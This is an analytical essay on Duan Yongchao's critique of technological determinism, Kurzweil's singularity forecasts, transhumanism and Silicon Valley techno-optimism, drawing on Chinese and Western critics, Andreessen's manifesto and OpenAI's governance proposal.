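# Duan Yongchao's critique of Western technological ideology and Silicon Valley narratives

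## Who Duan Yongchao is and which ideas the critique opposes

Duan Yongchao (段永朝) is a Chinese writer on the internet and digital technology. Duan mainly criticizes how people think about the internet, arguing that reductionism (explaining a whole entirely by the properties of its separate parts) does not suit something that now reaches into every layer of social, economic and cultural life. This criticism bears on technological determinism, the singularity, transhumanism and techno-optimism, which many readers associate with Silicon Valley.

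The best-documented part of Duan's career is 互联网前沿思想 ("Frontier Thinking on the Internet"), a new course for master's students at Peking University's School of Journalism and Communication. Duan taught it in 2011–2012, in ten lectures totaling thirty hours, then turned the lecture notes into a book, updating some of the material. These facts come from an undated text headed "possible preface" on 豆瓣 (Douban, a Chinese site where readers review books and films). The students already used the internet fluently as a tool, a window and a platform. Duan wanted them to ask what the internet had overturned and opened up, and thought this required a wider background drawn from several disciplines.

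The preface is unsigned and gives no book title. Attributing it to Duan is a reasonable inference, because a discussion thread on the same page names Duan and the ten lectures fit 互联网思想十讲 ("Ten Lectures on Internet Thought"), a book attributed to Duan. Duan is also credited with two other books, 互联网：碎片化生存 ("The Internet: Fragmented Existence") and 新物种起源：互联网的思想基石 ("The Origin of New Species: Intellectual Foundations of the Internet"), and with links to the think tank Weicao Zhiku (苇草智酷) and the Information Society 50 Forum (信息社会50人论坛). The dates and contents of those two books and Duan's role in the two organisations are unconfirmed, but the argument does not depend on them.

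That leaves only eight paragraphs of preface as evidence of what Duan thinks, with no chapter, lecture transcript or interview. A preface states conclusions and mostly omits the reasoning. This one also doesn't name any of the four ideas, Silicon Valley or any of its authors. Using Duan's premises to criticize the singularity, for example, extends them to an idea Duan does not discuss there. A reader who rejects that extension may still accept the premises.

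### Four ideas that come apart

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that this development determines how society changes. A hand-loom weaver in the 1820s might have been sure that the power loom would come whatever anyone did, and that village life would end when it came. That would make the weaver a determinist, even one who expected no good from machines, had never considered that they might think, and had no plans to live beyond a normal lifespan.

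The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The word comes from mathematics. Yin Chuanhong (尹传红, 2015), reviewing the Chinese edition in *预言一种“深刻的变化”* ("Prophesying a 'Profound Change'"), explains the term with the function y = 1/x, whose value grows without limit as x approaches zero, and with the black hole, where matter reaches infinite density.

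The comparison is a little misleading. According to Yin, Kurzweil describes technology as advancing exponentially, but an exponential curve never goes to infinity at a finite point, as 1/x does at zero. A quantity that doubles every two years becomes enormous within a century, but it is finite on every date, and no year on the curve stands out from its neighbours. Reaching infinity in finite time requires faster growth, such as a growth rate proportional to the square of the quantity. In that case dy/dt = ky², and the solution is y = 1/(C − kt), where C is one over the starting value, so y goes to infinity as t approaches C/k. The word "singularity" is therefore a metaphor when applied to an exponential forecast. Its definition refers to a loss of foresight, which depends on who is trying to foresee as much as on the curve.

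The historian Yuval Noah Harari shares the expectation but not the rest of the view. 数智奔流 (2026) published his conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, in Chinese as *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧* ("Harari: Humans Need Not Beat AI, but Knowing Where to Go Takes Wisdom"). In it, he says AI will very probably be smarter than people within ten years, which is at least the first half of the singularity. But he denies that the singularity is inevitable, and the tone of the interview is a warning.

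Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. Unlike the previous two ideas, it is a claim about what people should do, so no forecast can prove it. Someone can be a transhumanist without holding any of the other views on the list. For example, a biologist might work on drugs against ageing and hope to live to 150, but believe that research budgets and parliaments will determine whether the drugs ever exist, fear that only the rich would get them, and doubt that machines will ever think.

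Techno-optimism is the belief that technical progress will solve most human problems if it is left largely free. For example, a techno-optimist engineer might believe that cheap solar panels and better seeds will end most poverty as long as governments don't interfere. This engineer may have no interest in artificial intelligence or longer lives. The engineer is also not a technological determinist, because worrying about government interference only makes sense if governments can stop technical progress.

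The words "left largely free" matter in that definition because many people are hopeful about a technology but still want it governed. One is Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy. In *学者论道AI浪潮* ("Scholars Debate the AI Wave"), written for the business outlet Yicai, Lü Qian (吕倩, 2026) reports on a forum where Gong called AI an advanced productive force and said the technology itself was not a bubble. In the same speech, Gong asked for a global system of governance centred on the United Nations. An argument against techno-optimism therefore does not apply to Gong's position.

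In public, people usually discuss these ideas together. Minton Beddoes told Harari about asking Elon Musk what the world would look like in ten years. Musk answered that AI would far surpass people, that the future would be one of extreme abundance, and that people would not have much control over it. The first claim belongs to the singularity and the second to techno-optimism. The third sounds like determinism but differs from it, because people could choose freely now whether to build a machine and still lose control of it later.

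### The two claims inside determinism

The definition of technological determinism combines two claims that need to be separated. The first is that people cannot change the course of technology, whatever they want. The second is that technology determines social outcomes, including the shape of work, family and government.

The claim that a technology is bound to arrive is separate from the claim that it determines how people then live, and either can be true without the other. Even if every industrial country was bound to get the car, a given city could still end up with motorways and suburbs or with trams and narrow streets, and cities with much the same cars have done both. A village council might refuse a new road because it believes the road would inevitably empty the village within a generation, while also believing that its vote can stop the road from being built.

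Different evidence also counts against each claim, so refuting one does not refute the other. Cases in which people halted or redirected a technology count against the first. To challenge the second, a critic needs cases in which the same technology had different results in different societies.

Harari criticizes the first idea. According to 数智奔流, he says that people who drive the AI revolution and call its outcome inevitable are lightening their own responsibility for it. He may well be right about their motive, but a forecast that suits the forecaster can still be correct. Harari himself predicts that AI will take over large areas of life within ten years if the AI race keeps accelerating. The disagreement is over whether anyone can slow the race, and Harari replies that in 2026 people are still in control.

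Gong Ke made a related point at the forum, that the seventy years since the 1956 Dartmouth meeting are a history of human innovation, not of AI evolving by itself. This is hard to dispute as a description, but it is a weaker objection to determinism than it seems, because a determinist can accept that people took every step. If thousands of researchers and firms each act under pressure from the others, their combined choices may follow a course that none of them could have changed alone.

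Duan's position on the two claims is less clear than the label "critic" suggests. In the preface, Duan describes a surging historical tide and a network that swept across the world, carrying society, economy, culture and daily life along with it. Duan also writes that ideas of privacy and intellectual property were already full of holes in the face of the internet's waves. These phrases come close to the second claim, since in all of them technology moves and society gives way. The preface doesn't address the first claim, unless one reads it into the word "tide". The imagery of a preface is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat Duan as a plain opponent of determinism. Duan's stated quarrel is with reductionist ways of understanding the internet, and a person can reject those and still believe that the internet remakes everything it touches.

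### How Kurzweil reached Chinese readers

China Machine Press published the Chinese edition of *The Singularity Is Near*, translated by Li Qingcheng, Dong Zhenhua and Tian Yuan. Yin, an editor at the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, dates it to March 2013. In a warm 2015 review, Yin traces Kurzweil's path from a first encounter with computers at age twelve through inventions including a flatbed scanner, a reading machine and a digital music synthesiser. Yin considers Kurzweil's early predictions for the 1990s and the early 21st century broad and quite accurate. Yin mentions strong doubts about Kurzweil's views but names no doubter and gives no objection, and near the end quotes praise from Bill Gates and the inventor Dean Kamen.

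Yin's Chinese name for Kurzweil's central theory, 加速回归理论, may have caused confusion. Kurzweil's English phrase is "accelerating returns", where "returns" means yield, because progress produces the means for faster progress. But 回归 ordinarily means going back to something or, in statistics, regression, so a reader who knew the theory only by that name would have had trouble guessing what it was about.

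A blog post probably reached more people than the book did. William Wang (王威廉, 2015) describes the post and its spread in *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory"). Tim Urban, an American blogger, published a long essay on the road to superintelligence in January 2015. A Chinese translation appeared in February and spread widely on WeChat, China's main messaging app, under a title that described it as the strongest argument yet, in three parts, that AI was reaching the singularity. The translation ended by comparing the arrival of a superintelligent AI to an all-powerful god coming down to earth and asking whether the god would be kind.

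Wang, then a doctoral student in AI at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the article in June to argue that none of this was science. Of its three arguments, which are of very unequal worth, the best is about what a scientific theory is. The US National Academy of Sciences defines a theory as a well-supported explanation of some aspect of the natural world that brings together facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses. Wang objected that singularity theory offers no exact mathematical statement, proof, testable measure or repeatable experiment. This is a fair point about the word "theory", but it does not show that the forecast is false, since a forecast can come true without a theory behind it.

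Wang's second argument is about Kurzweil personally. Wang searched the paper archive of the main international AI association and found nothing by Kurzweil, disputed Kurzweil's claims to have invented speech synthesis and speech recognition, and suggested that the singularity helped sell Kurzweil's own brand of longevity supplements. The tone is scathing, and the evidence is selective. For lack of space, Wang left readers to find out whether Kurzweil invented the scanner and the reading machine for the blind, two of the inventions Yin credits to him. Nobody can judge from a publication record what machines will be able to do in 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for the singularity.

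The third argument was that AI was too weak to worry about. Wang wrote that speech recognition failed on children, old people and strong accents, that translation from Chinese into English was mediocre, and that deep learning had made no breakthrough in reasoning, logic, planning or robotics. On whether machines might surpass people within ten years, Wang pointed to a picture of a translation that read, in English, "translation server error", and expected similar failures to continue. This was a reasonable assessment in 2015 but is now out of date. According to Gong Ke's short history at the 2026 forum, models rose from 25% on four-option questions, the score expected from guessing, to above 70% in the years after 2020.

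Within a few months in 2015, Chinese readers could read about the singularity as a promise in Yin's review, as the coming of a god on WeChat and as a sales pitch in Wang's article. Wang summarises the idea as human civilisation ending in 2045 and, a sentence later, as people merging with machines and living for ever. Wang's refutation does not separate the first claim, a forecast of machine power, from the second, which is the transhumanist hope. Duan's course ended about three years before these pieces appeared, so the lectures, at least, cannot have been a response to them.

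The prediction has since spread from blogs to conferences. 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026), a news article on the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference, reports that the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Whitfield Diffie told the audience in June that machine intelligence would surpass people by 2050 and run the world. A month later, at the forum where Gong Ke spoke, the philosopher Tong Shijun acknowledged that AI might produce another kind of civilisation that surpasses the human one, but drew no transhumanist conclusion from this. Tong said that people should go on thinking for themselves even when a machine could do it for them, and should let AI be an assistant or at most an agent, but never the master.

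## The arguments against determinism, the singularity and Silicon Valley optimism

William Wang's complaint that the singularity has no exact mathematical statement was a little unfair, because Kurzweil does give growth rates and dates. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, sets out the reasoning in the first chapter. It comes down to four premises:

1. Each technical advance supplies tools for making the next, so progress feeds on itself and grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns and traces it back through biological evolution.
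2. Computing shows the law at work. In 2005 the power of information technology was doubling about every year, by Kurzweil's estimate, and the growth rate was itself rising because cheaper computers attract more research money.
3. Machines will therefore match human intelligence and then pass it. Engineers will copy the brain's methods, and by the end of the 2020s computers will pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell a machine's conversation from a person's. Machines will then redesign themselves, faster each time.
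4. People will merge with the machines. Tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will add machine intelligence to the biological kind, and because only the machine part keeps growing, it will end up doing most of the thinking.

Kurzweil is less thoroughly optimistic about technology than his reputation suggests. He calls the outcome neither utopian nor dystopian, and warns that it will also strengthen people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations.

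### A thousand times the twentieth century

The book's most striking figures come from one rule, that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. If the rate in 2000 is one "year of progress" per calendar year, the rate after t years is 2^(t/10), and total progress since 2000 is the area under that curve, about 14.4 × (2^(t/10) − 1). This total reaches 20 after about twelve and a half years and 40 after about nineteen, so the second twenty years' worth takes less than seven. Kurzweil gives fourteen years for the first twenty years' worth and seven for the second.

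For the whole century, the formula gives about 14,800 years of progress, while Kurzweil gives about 20,000. His figure is higher because it credits each decade with the speed reached only at its end. The difference matters little to the argument, since ten doublings multiply the speed by 1,024 and the twenty-first century gets about a thousand times the progress of the twentieth either way.

The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book on human enhancement, objects that this reasoning soon becomes absurd if taken literally. Bess starts from Kurzweil's twenty, fourteen and seven years "and so on", but the result depends on how the series continues. If each stretch took half as long as the one before, 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. This doesn't happen under Kurzweil's rule, where successive stretches take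 about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, shrinking more and more slowly.

Bess's broader claim, that exponential growth is unsustainable in practice, is harder to dismiss. Under the rule, every calendar year by 2100 would have to bring as much progress as a thousand years at the speed of 2000. Kurzweil accepts that unaided people could not keep up, but replies that enhanced scientists could. A thousand of them, each thinking a thousand times faster than today's scientists, would experience a year as a millennium. But a trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years, however fast the scientists think. Better simulations of the body might replace some trials, though scientists would first have to check them against patients.

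There is also no agreed unit of progress. Kurzweil's long-run evidence is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, that shows how long ago each happened and how much time passed before the next. The points fall close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, even when he combines fifteen lists from different compilers. But people remember recent events in more detail. A family history might record one event from the 1700s, three from the 1800s and a dozen from the past thirty years, which would produce a similar chart even if the family's life had never sped up. Combining fifteen lists evens out individual quirks, but it can't remove a bias that all the compilers share.

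### What the 2024 book changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates, 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity. He now expects humans to merge with machines mainly through a link between the upper layers of the brain and computers in the cloud, which he predicts for the 2030s. He also warns more bluntly that people's survival is in question if they fail to handle the scientific, ethical, social and political problems.

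The computing figures changed more than the dates did. He writes that one dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, which fits the doubling time of about sixteen months he now gives. The yearly doubling he gave in 2005 would have multiplied it by about 260,000 over the same eighteen years or so. The comparison is rough, because the 2005 figure also covered speed, capacity and bandwidth. He predicted in the earlier book that growth would speed up, but by his own numbers it seems to have slowed. This reduces the second premise to ordinary exponential growth, which is still remarkable.

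### Does progress that feeds on itself have to be exponential?

The first premise moves from feedback to exponential growth without enough support. Riley Harris, summarising a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad against the singularity hypothesis, describes the usual argument, in which an AI system improves itself, becomes better at doing so, and after many rounds is far smarter than people. The argument needs an assumption about how much each round adds.

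Suppose a technology's level y grows at the rate k·y^p. When p is 1, growth is exponential. When p is ½, progress still speeds up further progress, but growth is only quadratic. Starting from 1 with k = 1, y reaches about 22,000 after ten units of time if p is 1, and 36 if p is ½. The value of p depends on whether new tools improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Similarly, better drills help oil companies find oil, but the companies have already emptied the easy wells.

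Kurzweil has good examples to support his view. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. If output doubled every year, the work would end in the fourteenth year, and the project finished in 2003.

Other forecasts in the same book did badly. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that this would take five to ten years. The successful weight-loss drugs came later than that and work largely by reducing appetite. Kurzweil also expected that machines in the 2020s would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials, but in late 2026 nobody is close to having one. Progress in genome sequencing was a good guide to how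 fast computing-like tasks would advance, but not to the rest of medicine or to manufacturing.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) calls the story of the singularity simple and wrong, and says its boldness leads readers to set aside their disbelief. He lists what readers must accept to believe it, including superintelligent conscious beings, robots swimming in the bloodstream and direct communication between minds. His point about boldness concerns persuasion and cannot show that any of the predictions is false. His list is still useful because the items have progressed so unevenly since 2008. Machine intelligence has come much further than most sceptics expected, while the bloodstream robots have hardly advanced, so a single curve of progress never applied to all of them.

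### Duan's objection and the brain

Duan's preface on Douban claims that any attempt to understand the internet from one of its parts, or by reduction, is bound to be shallow and to fail. If extended from the internet to Kurzweil, this claim becomes an objection to the second and third premises, which take one measurable part of civilisation, the price and power of computers, as a guide to the whole. The preface does not object to the first or fourth premise.

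An example in Kurzweil's book shows the limits of this objection. In the mid-1980s the internet had tens of thousands of nodes and the number was doubling every year, so anyone who extrapolated the trend could expect tens of millions ten years later. That reasoning was reductive, yet it worked, so "bound to fail" is too strong for predictions of the internet's size. But no one in 1985 could have used node counts to predict what would happen to privacy or to the ownership of ideas, which is the sort of question Duan wanted students to ask. Kurzweil and Duan could both be right about the internet, because they were trying to explain different things.

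The objection is weaker when applied to intelligence. Kurzweil describes the brain as massively parallel and self-organising, and in a heading in his chapter on copying it, he says that it uses emergent properties, meaning abilities that appear only when many parts interact. If intelligence can emerge from interacting neurons, it might also emerge from interacting parts of a machine. Complexity thinking gives no reason to expect intelligence only in living tissue, so a critic needs a further argument that machines lack something intelligence requires.

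The Chinese paper *基于ChatGPT的人工智能奇点论反思* ("Rethinking the Singularity Theory of Artificial Intelligence Based on ChatGPT") argues that singularity theory assumes that the world is number and that people are machines, and that it mistakes a machine's automatic operation for autonomy. It also says that comparing data to experience leaves out the social and historical content of human intelligence. Someone who learned a trade from a parent has a history with it that a trained model lacks. This may be a good reason not to call the model a person, but it is a weaker reason to doubt the forecast, because a firm choosing between a translator and a machine will mostly compare the translations and the price.

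### What falling costs support

Computing, at least, keeps getting cheaper. At Kurzweil's rate, with computing power per dollar doubling every sixteen months, the same calculation costs about 40% less each year, and better software can make a given task cheaper still.

Falling costs broadly support the second premise. They are weaker evidence for the third, because price does not measure ability. A model that passes the same exam for a tenth of the money is no more capable than before, although its owner can run ten copies for the old price. Judging whether machines are surpassing people requires looking at what the best machines can do. That evidence is much stronger in 2026 than when Kurzweil or Nordmann wrote, even though the main advances did not come through the brain-copying route Kurzweil described.

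Cheap intelligence also has little bearing on the merger. The price of an exam answer doesn't affect whether surgeons can safely link a brain to a data centre, whether the link would carry thoughts in a usable form, or whether many people would want it. If AI works well outside the body, people have less reason to accept the surgery.

The fourth premise rests on a view of what a person is. The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, says that transhumanists think the human mind can be reduced to information. Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist" and points out that the particles in his brain and body change within weeks while their pattern continues. That is a fair argument against tying a person to particular atoms, but it doesn't show that any continuation of the pattern is the same person, since two perfect copies would each continue it and then live different lives.

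The merger avoids copying, but by 2045, according to Kurzweil, the machine part will have extended people's minds millions of times over, leaving the biological part a tiny share of the whole. Someone who cares about the biological part might find it hard to tell this from replacement. In 2005 Kurzweil answered that the result will still be human, because humans are the species that seeks to go beyond its limits. That definition can't reassure someone worried about being replaced, because almost any sufficiently ambitious successor would count as human.

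We also can't infer from a price trend what a good society would do with the savings. Suppose a town clinic can have AI read its scans for a cent instead of a euro. It might use the money to see more patients, or its owners might dismiss half the nurses and keep the savings. The technology is the same in both cases, and the clinic's ownership and legal obligations will probably matter more than a further fall in price.

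### When one company waits

A determinist could accept all of this about outcomes and still insist that nobody can stop the technology from arriving. To test that claim, suppose a leading AI company delays training its next model by six weeks to improve its security, while its rivals carry on as before.

The company's own model then arrives about six weeks late. The first appearance of a dangerous capability anywhere may be delayed much less, because a rival can get there first. If the company was only a week ahead of the next laboratory, its six-week wait delays the capability by one week.

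Both sides can use this case. Nothing in the machinery prevents the company from waiting, so the technology does not dictate the date. But the company's restraint changes little on its own, because competition limits its influence. This differs from a limit set by the technology. Training a large model takes many chips and a lot of electricity whatever anyone decides, whereas a company needs to start before its rival only while the rival is also racing. If all the leading laboratories waited six weeks, the delay would probably be much closer to six weeks.

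The Chinese paper on ChatGPT makes the related Marxist argument that singularity theory overlooks how the logic of capital governs the development of technology. This logic explains much of what companies do, but governments that fear falling behind one another can race to develop technology even when they aren't seeking profit.

People have sometimes restrained competition, though a determinist might argue that it is as good as a law of nature if no one can end it. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and manufacturers that would have lost business by stopping alone stopped together. It helped that substitutes were available and that factories were fairly easy to identify. An agreement on AI would be harder to check, and the gains from breaking it might be larger. These political obstacles are reasons to expect the race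 to continue, but a treaty or a law could change them. Duan's image of a historical tide does not distinguish the pull of the technology from the pressure of competitors.

### From the Californian ideology to proposed limits

The belief that such races are best left alone is not new. In 1995 the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron published "The Californian Ideology", an essay about the outlook they saw in Silicon Valley. They argued that it combined the counterculture of 1960s San Francisco with free-market economics through a shared faith that information technology would free individuals and make governments matter less. Their best objection was that public money, much of it from the US military, had paid for a large part of early computing and the networks that became the internet, so the industry owed its existence partly to the state whose role it wanted to reduce.

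Marc Andreessen, who helped write an early web browser and became a venture capitalist, later defended technological optimism in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). The manifesto says that more technology can solve any material problem and that slowing AI down causes preventable deaths. It lists the precautionary principle and tech ethics among the ideas it opposes. Andreessen is right that delay can be deadly, since many people can die when a vaccine arrives a year late. But haste can also cause deaths, so someone has to compare the two risks for each technology.

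The manifesto also calls for people to deliberately push technology forward to fulfil Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. This implies that the law depends on what people do, so Andreessen, though a techno-optimist, argues against determinism on this point at least.

Duan's preface begins an objection to this optimism. On Douban, Duan describes two challenges, overturning outdated ideas of privacy and intellectual property and then working out new ones, and admits that the book cannot yet build the new theory. Applied to the manifesto, the point is that a technology can make an old rule obsolete without supplying a replacement. An optimist could answer that societies usually adapt, as they did to printing, but that adaptation took a long time and required legislation. Parliament passed Britain's first copyright statute in 1710, about 260 years after Gutenberg's press.

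People in Silicon Valley do not hold a single view, and some of them differ from Andreessen's manifesto. In May 2023, about five months before the manifesto, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, a leading AI company, published "Governance of superintelligence". They suggested that the leading laboratories could agree to limit how fast AI's abilities grow each year. They also wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the most powerful projects.

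Chinese writers have noticed the division too. In *AI 时代的数智治理* ("Digital and Intelligent Governance in the AI Era"), Chen Yun (陈云, 2025) describes a confrontation between effective accelerationism, which wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and "super-alignment", which gives priority to keeping very powerful AI under human direction. Others still concentrate on accelerationism. In June 2026 the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (二十一世紀) published an essay titled *加速主義* ("Accelerationism"). Its subtitle is a question about whether accelerationism is a second Washington Consensus, the first being the free-market programme that Washington-based institutions urged on indebted countries in the 1980s and 1990s.

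The disagreement within the industry may be shallower than it appears. OpenAI has kept building more capable systems, and a proposal for limits has little effect on the company until there is agreement on how to measure them. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, partly because it lies on the technological path people are already following. That argument comes close to determinism, and it suited a company that was building the technology. But their proposal gives governments a role, which partly answers Barbrook and Cameron's old complaint that the state was left out.

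## The assumptions beneath digital technology and the call to rethink civilization

Andreessen and the OpenAI founders disagree about how far governments should direct technology. Duan's lectures at Peking University began with the ideas about knowledge, society and property that people bring to such an argument. In the preface on Douban, Duan bases the course on "three foundations and one dilemma". The foundations are complexity thinking, social network analysis and the theory of the public sphere, and the dilemma concerns privacy and intellectual property. Duan uses each of the four to challenge an older assumption but gives no examples, although the internet's history has many.

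### The three foundations

Complexity thinking studies systems whose overall behaviour arises from many interactions and can't be understood by examining each part separately. Duan calls it a thorough critique and revision of reductionist science. Duan admits that the early internet seemed to have nothing to do with complexity, but thinks the connection appeared once the network had spread everywhere and become basic infrastructure.

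In February 2008, for example, Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube, and Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a false route to some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement leaked to a partner company in Hong Kong, which passed it on to the rest of the world. When two routes overlap, routers use the one that covers the smaller block of addresses, and Pakistan Telecom's block was a quarter the size of YouTube's. Much of the world's YouTube traffic therefore went to Pakistan, and the site was unreachable for about two hours. Nearly every router was following its rules, so an engineer who inspected them one at a time would have found little wrong.

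Social network analysis maps who is connected to whom and uses the pattern to explain what people do. According to Duan, it overturned the habit of studying society separately from the economy and politics, through a process Duan calls "embedding". The word probably comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who argued in 1985 that people do business inside networks of personal relations. For example, the Chinese shopping site Pinduoduo, founded in 2015, grew by offering lower prices to customers who recruited friends on WeChat to buy with them. Goods and prices alone don't explain how the company found its customers.

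The method also has experimental support. In 2022 Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues reported experiments in which LinkedIn randomly varied the new contacts it suggested to more than 20 million users. Moderately weak ties led to more job moves than the strongest ones. The researchers measured the strength of a tie partly by counting mutual contacts, which leaves out nearly everything that matters to two friends, but they still learned something about how people find work. This is awkward for Duan, who writes that simplifying accounts of the internet are bound to be shallow but builds the course on a method that simplifies a friendship to a line between two points.

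The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas used the term "public sphere" for the space in which citizens debate common affairs. In 1962 he described how it grew up around the coffee houses and newspapers of the eighteenth century, then declined as large companies, parties and advertisers took it over. Duan accepts this account but puts it more harshly, writing that the old public sphere has become an appendage of power and interest groups, and even a gorgeous disguise for modern society. Duan also attacks the assumption that debate there produces "public reason", using a slang word for "thing" to describe it as something only rationalists believe in. Duan adds that public space on the internet is very different, but does not explain how in the preface.

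The legal scholar Lu Yufeng (陆宇峰) offers a partial answer in *信息社会中的技术反噬效应及其法治挑战* ("Technological Backlash in the Information Society and Its Challenges to the Rule of Law"). People once hoped that information technology would bring society close to Habermas's "ideal speech situation", in which everyone exchanges facts and reasons without pressure and reaches agreement. After studying four online controversies in China, Lu concluded that misuse of the technology was instead letting worse information drive out better, exposing people to surveillance, deepening exclusion and obstructing dissent. In one notorious example, Wei Zexi, a student with a rare cancer, found a hospital through a paid search result on Baidu, China's leading search engine. His family spent heavily there on a treatment that did not work, and he died in 2016.

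Lu keeps Habermas's ideal of the public sphere and holds internet companies largely responsible for the failure to meet it. Duan seems to doubt the ideal itself, which makes it harder to say what the public sphere has declined from. Duan could still object to companies controlling the forum without believing in public reason, just as tenants could object to their landlord paying the chair of their meeting even if they would never have agreed about anything. But that objection would need another standard, such as equal access, and the preface doesn't offer one.

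### Why accounts built from the parts should fail

Duan's case against reductionism is short enough to set out in full:

1. The internet is a complex system.
2. Nobody can understand a complex system from its parts.
3. Therefore any account of the internet built from its parts will fail.

The conclusion follows, and few people would dispute the first premise. Whether the second is true depends on whether explaining a system from its parts can include the connections between them. Engineers explained the YouTube failure within days, using the rules that routers follow and a record of which networks had passed on the false route. The premise is false if that counts as understanding the system from its parts. Otherwise, it is true almost by definition, but the conclusion then applies only to people who ignore connections altogether, which hardly anyone who studies the internet does.

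Totals can be predictable even when individuals are not, which weakens a practical claim Duan could make instead, that there are too many interactions for anyone to follow. Suppose each of a million people independently has a one-in-ten chance of using a video site at nine in the evening. The expected audience is 100,000, and the typical deviation from it is √(1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 300, or 0.3%, so the company can plan its capacity without understanding individual viewers.

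That calculation assumes that viewers act independently, but people online often copy one another. If every pair of viewers has a correlation of 0.01, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 999,999 × 0.01, or about 10,000. The typical deviation rises a hundredfold, to about 30,000 viewers, or 30% of the expected audience. Duan's conclusion and reasoning are both right here, because a forecaster who studied viewers one at a time would find the same one-in-ten chance whether or not they copied one another, and would miss this difference.

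Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested the effect of copying in an experiment they published in 2006. They let about 14,000 visitors to a website listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The rest each entered one of eight separate "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. One song ranked 26th among visitors without this information, but first in one world and 40th in another.

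Even so, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, and popularity was consistently more unequal when listeners could see the download counts. A record company could have forecast that a few songwould take a large share of the downloads, but not which ones. Duan's warning therefore applies more to picking a winner than to describing the overall pattern.

The unpredictability of complex systems also undermines both Kurzweil's promise of abundance and pessimists' predictions of ruin. Uncertainty can justify caution when a mistake would be hard to undo. For example, a family that doesn't know whether the town's only factory will close may sensibly rent for a year instead of taking out a thirty-year mortgage. But they also need to judge how bad it would be to own a house there after a closure, and they can't get that judgement from complexity thinking.

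A techno-optimist could accept everything Duan writes about complexity and conclude that governments should leave technology alone, a conclusion that would suit Andreessen better than Duan. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument, that economies are too complex for governments to steer in detail. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, celebrated self-organising systems in *Out of Control* (1994), which many people in China's internet industry read after its translation in 2010.

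### Privacy and intellectual property

Duan describes privacy protection and intellectual property as typical products of the industrial age. In Duan's account, they fixed the gains of industrial civilization in law and then became so deeply ingrained that people now see a legal construction as fair and reasonable. Duan seems to be attacking the assumption that each piece of information belongs to someone who can decide what happens to it.

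That assumption fails for phone contacts. Suppose an app asks its users to upload their address books and 2% of phone owners agree. If someone's number is in 150 phones, the chance that at least one owner uploads it is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%, even if that person refuses. Social network analysis is useful here because the leak depends on who knows whom.

The history only partly supports Duan's account. Privacy fits fairly well, since the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a legal right to privacy in 1890 in response to instant photography and newspaper gossip. But Britain's copyright statute of 1710 is older than the steam-powered factory. And an idea can outlive the conditions that produced it, so an industrial origin wouldn't make it obsolete.

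Lawmakers and programmers have also found uses for the old ideas since computers arrived. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gave individuals rights to see, correct and delete data about themselves, strengthening the individual control that Duan's lectures had treated as outdated a decade earlier. In 1989, the programmer Richard Stallman had put copyright to an unexpected use with a licence that lets anyone copy and change a program but requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source code on the same terms. Neither example solves the address-book problem, but both suggest that people can repair some of the old law without first overturning it.

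Ma Changshan (马长山, 2018), a law professor in Shanghai, is closer to Duan. In *智能互联网时代的法律变革* ("Legal Change in the Age of the Intelligent Internet"), Ma argues that existing rules no longer properly cover a life that is both physical and virtual and in which algorithms play a leading part. Ma calls for a "legal revolution" that would bring, among other things, new ideas of justice for data, code and algorithms, regulation through code, and built-in controls on risk. Ma thus takes up the constructive work that Duan's preface leaves undone. But a principle of data justice doesn't by itself settle the hardest choices, such as whether one person may upload another's number.

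### What Duan asks people to rethink

The preface doesn't explicitly call for rethinking civilization, and no later talk or essay by Duan has surfaced that does. The nearest thing is the aim of taking apart the "traditional industrial way of thinking". Together, the four parts of the course make this aim fairly specific. People would have to reconsider whether they can understand a system by dividing it up, whether the economy is separate from personal relations, whether public debate is rational, and whether the law should treat information as something a person controls or owns.

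Duan hoped that discussing these questions in class would at least expose students to the difficulties. The preface contains no call for companies or governments to act. An editor who had taken the course might be slower to print that a single app caused a revolution, and would ask who was connected to whom before it started. The course would not help that editor decide whether to support a particular privacy bill.

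Duan's lack of a programme matters less in a course than it would in a manifesto, because students can learn to see a problem before anyone has solved it. But it limits what a reader can take from him as an opponent of Silicon Valley. Duan criticizes a way of thinking that a factory manager in any country might share, whereas Barbrook and Cameron objected to a political outlook.

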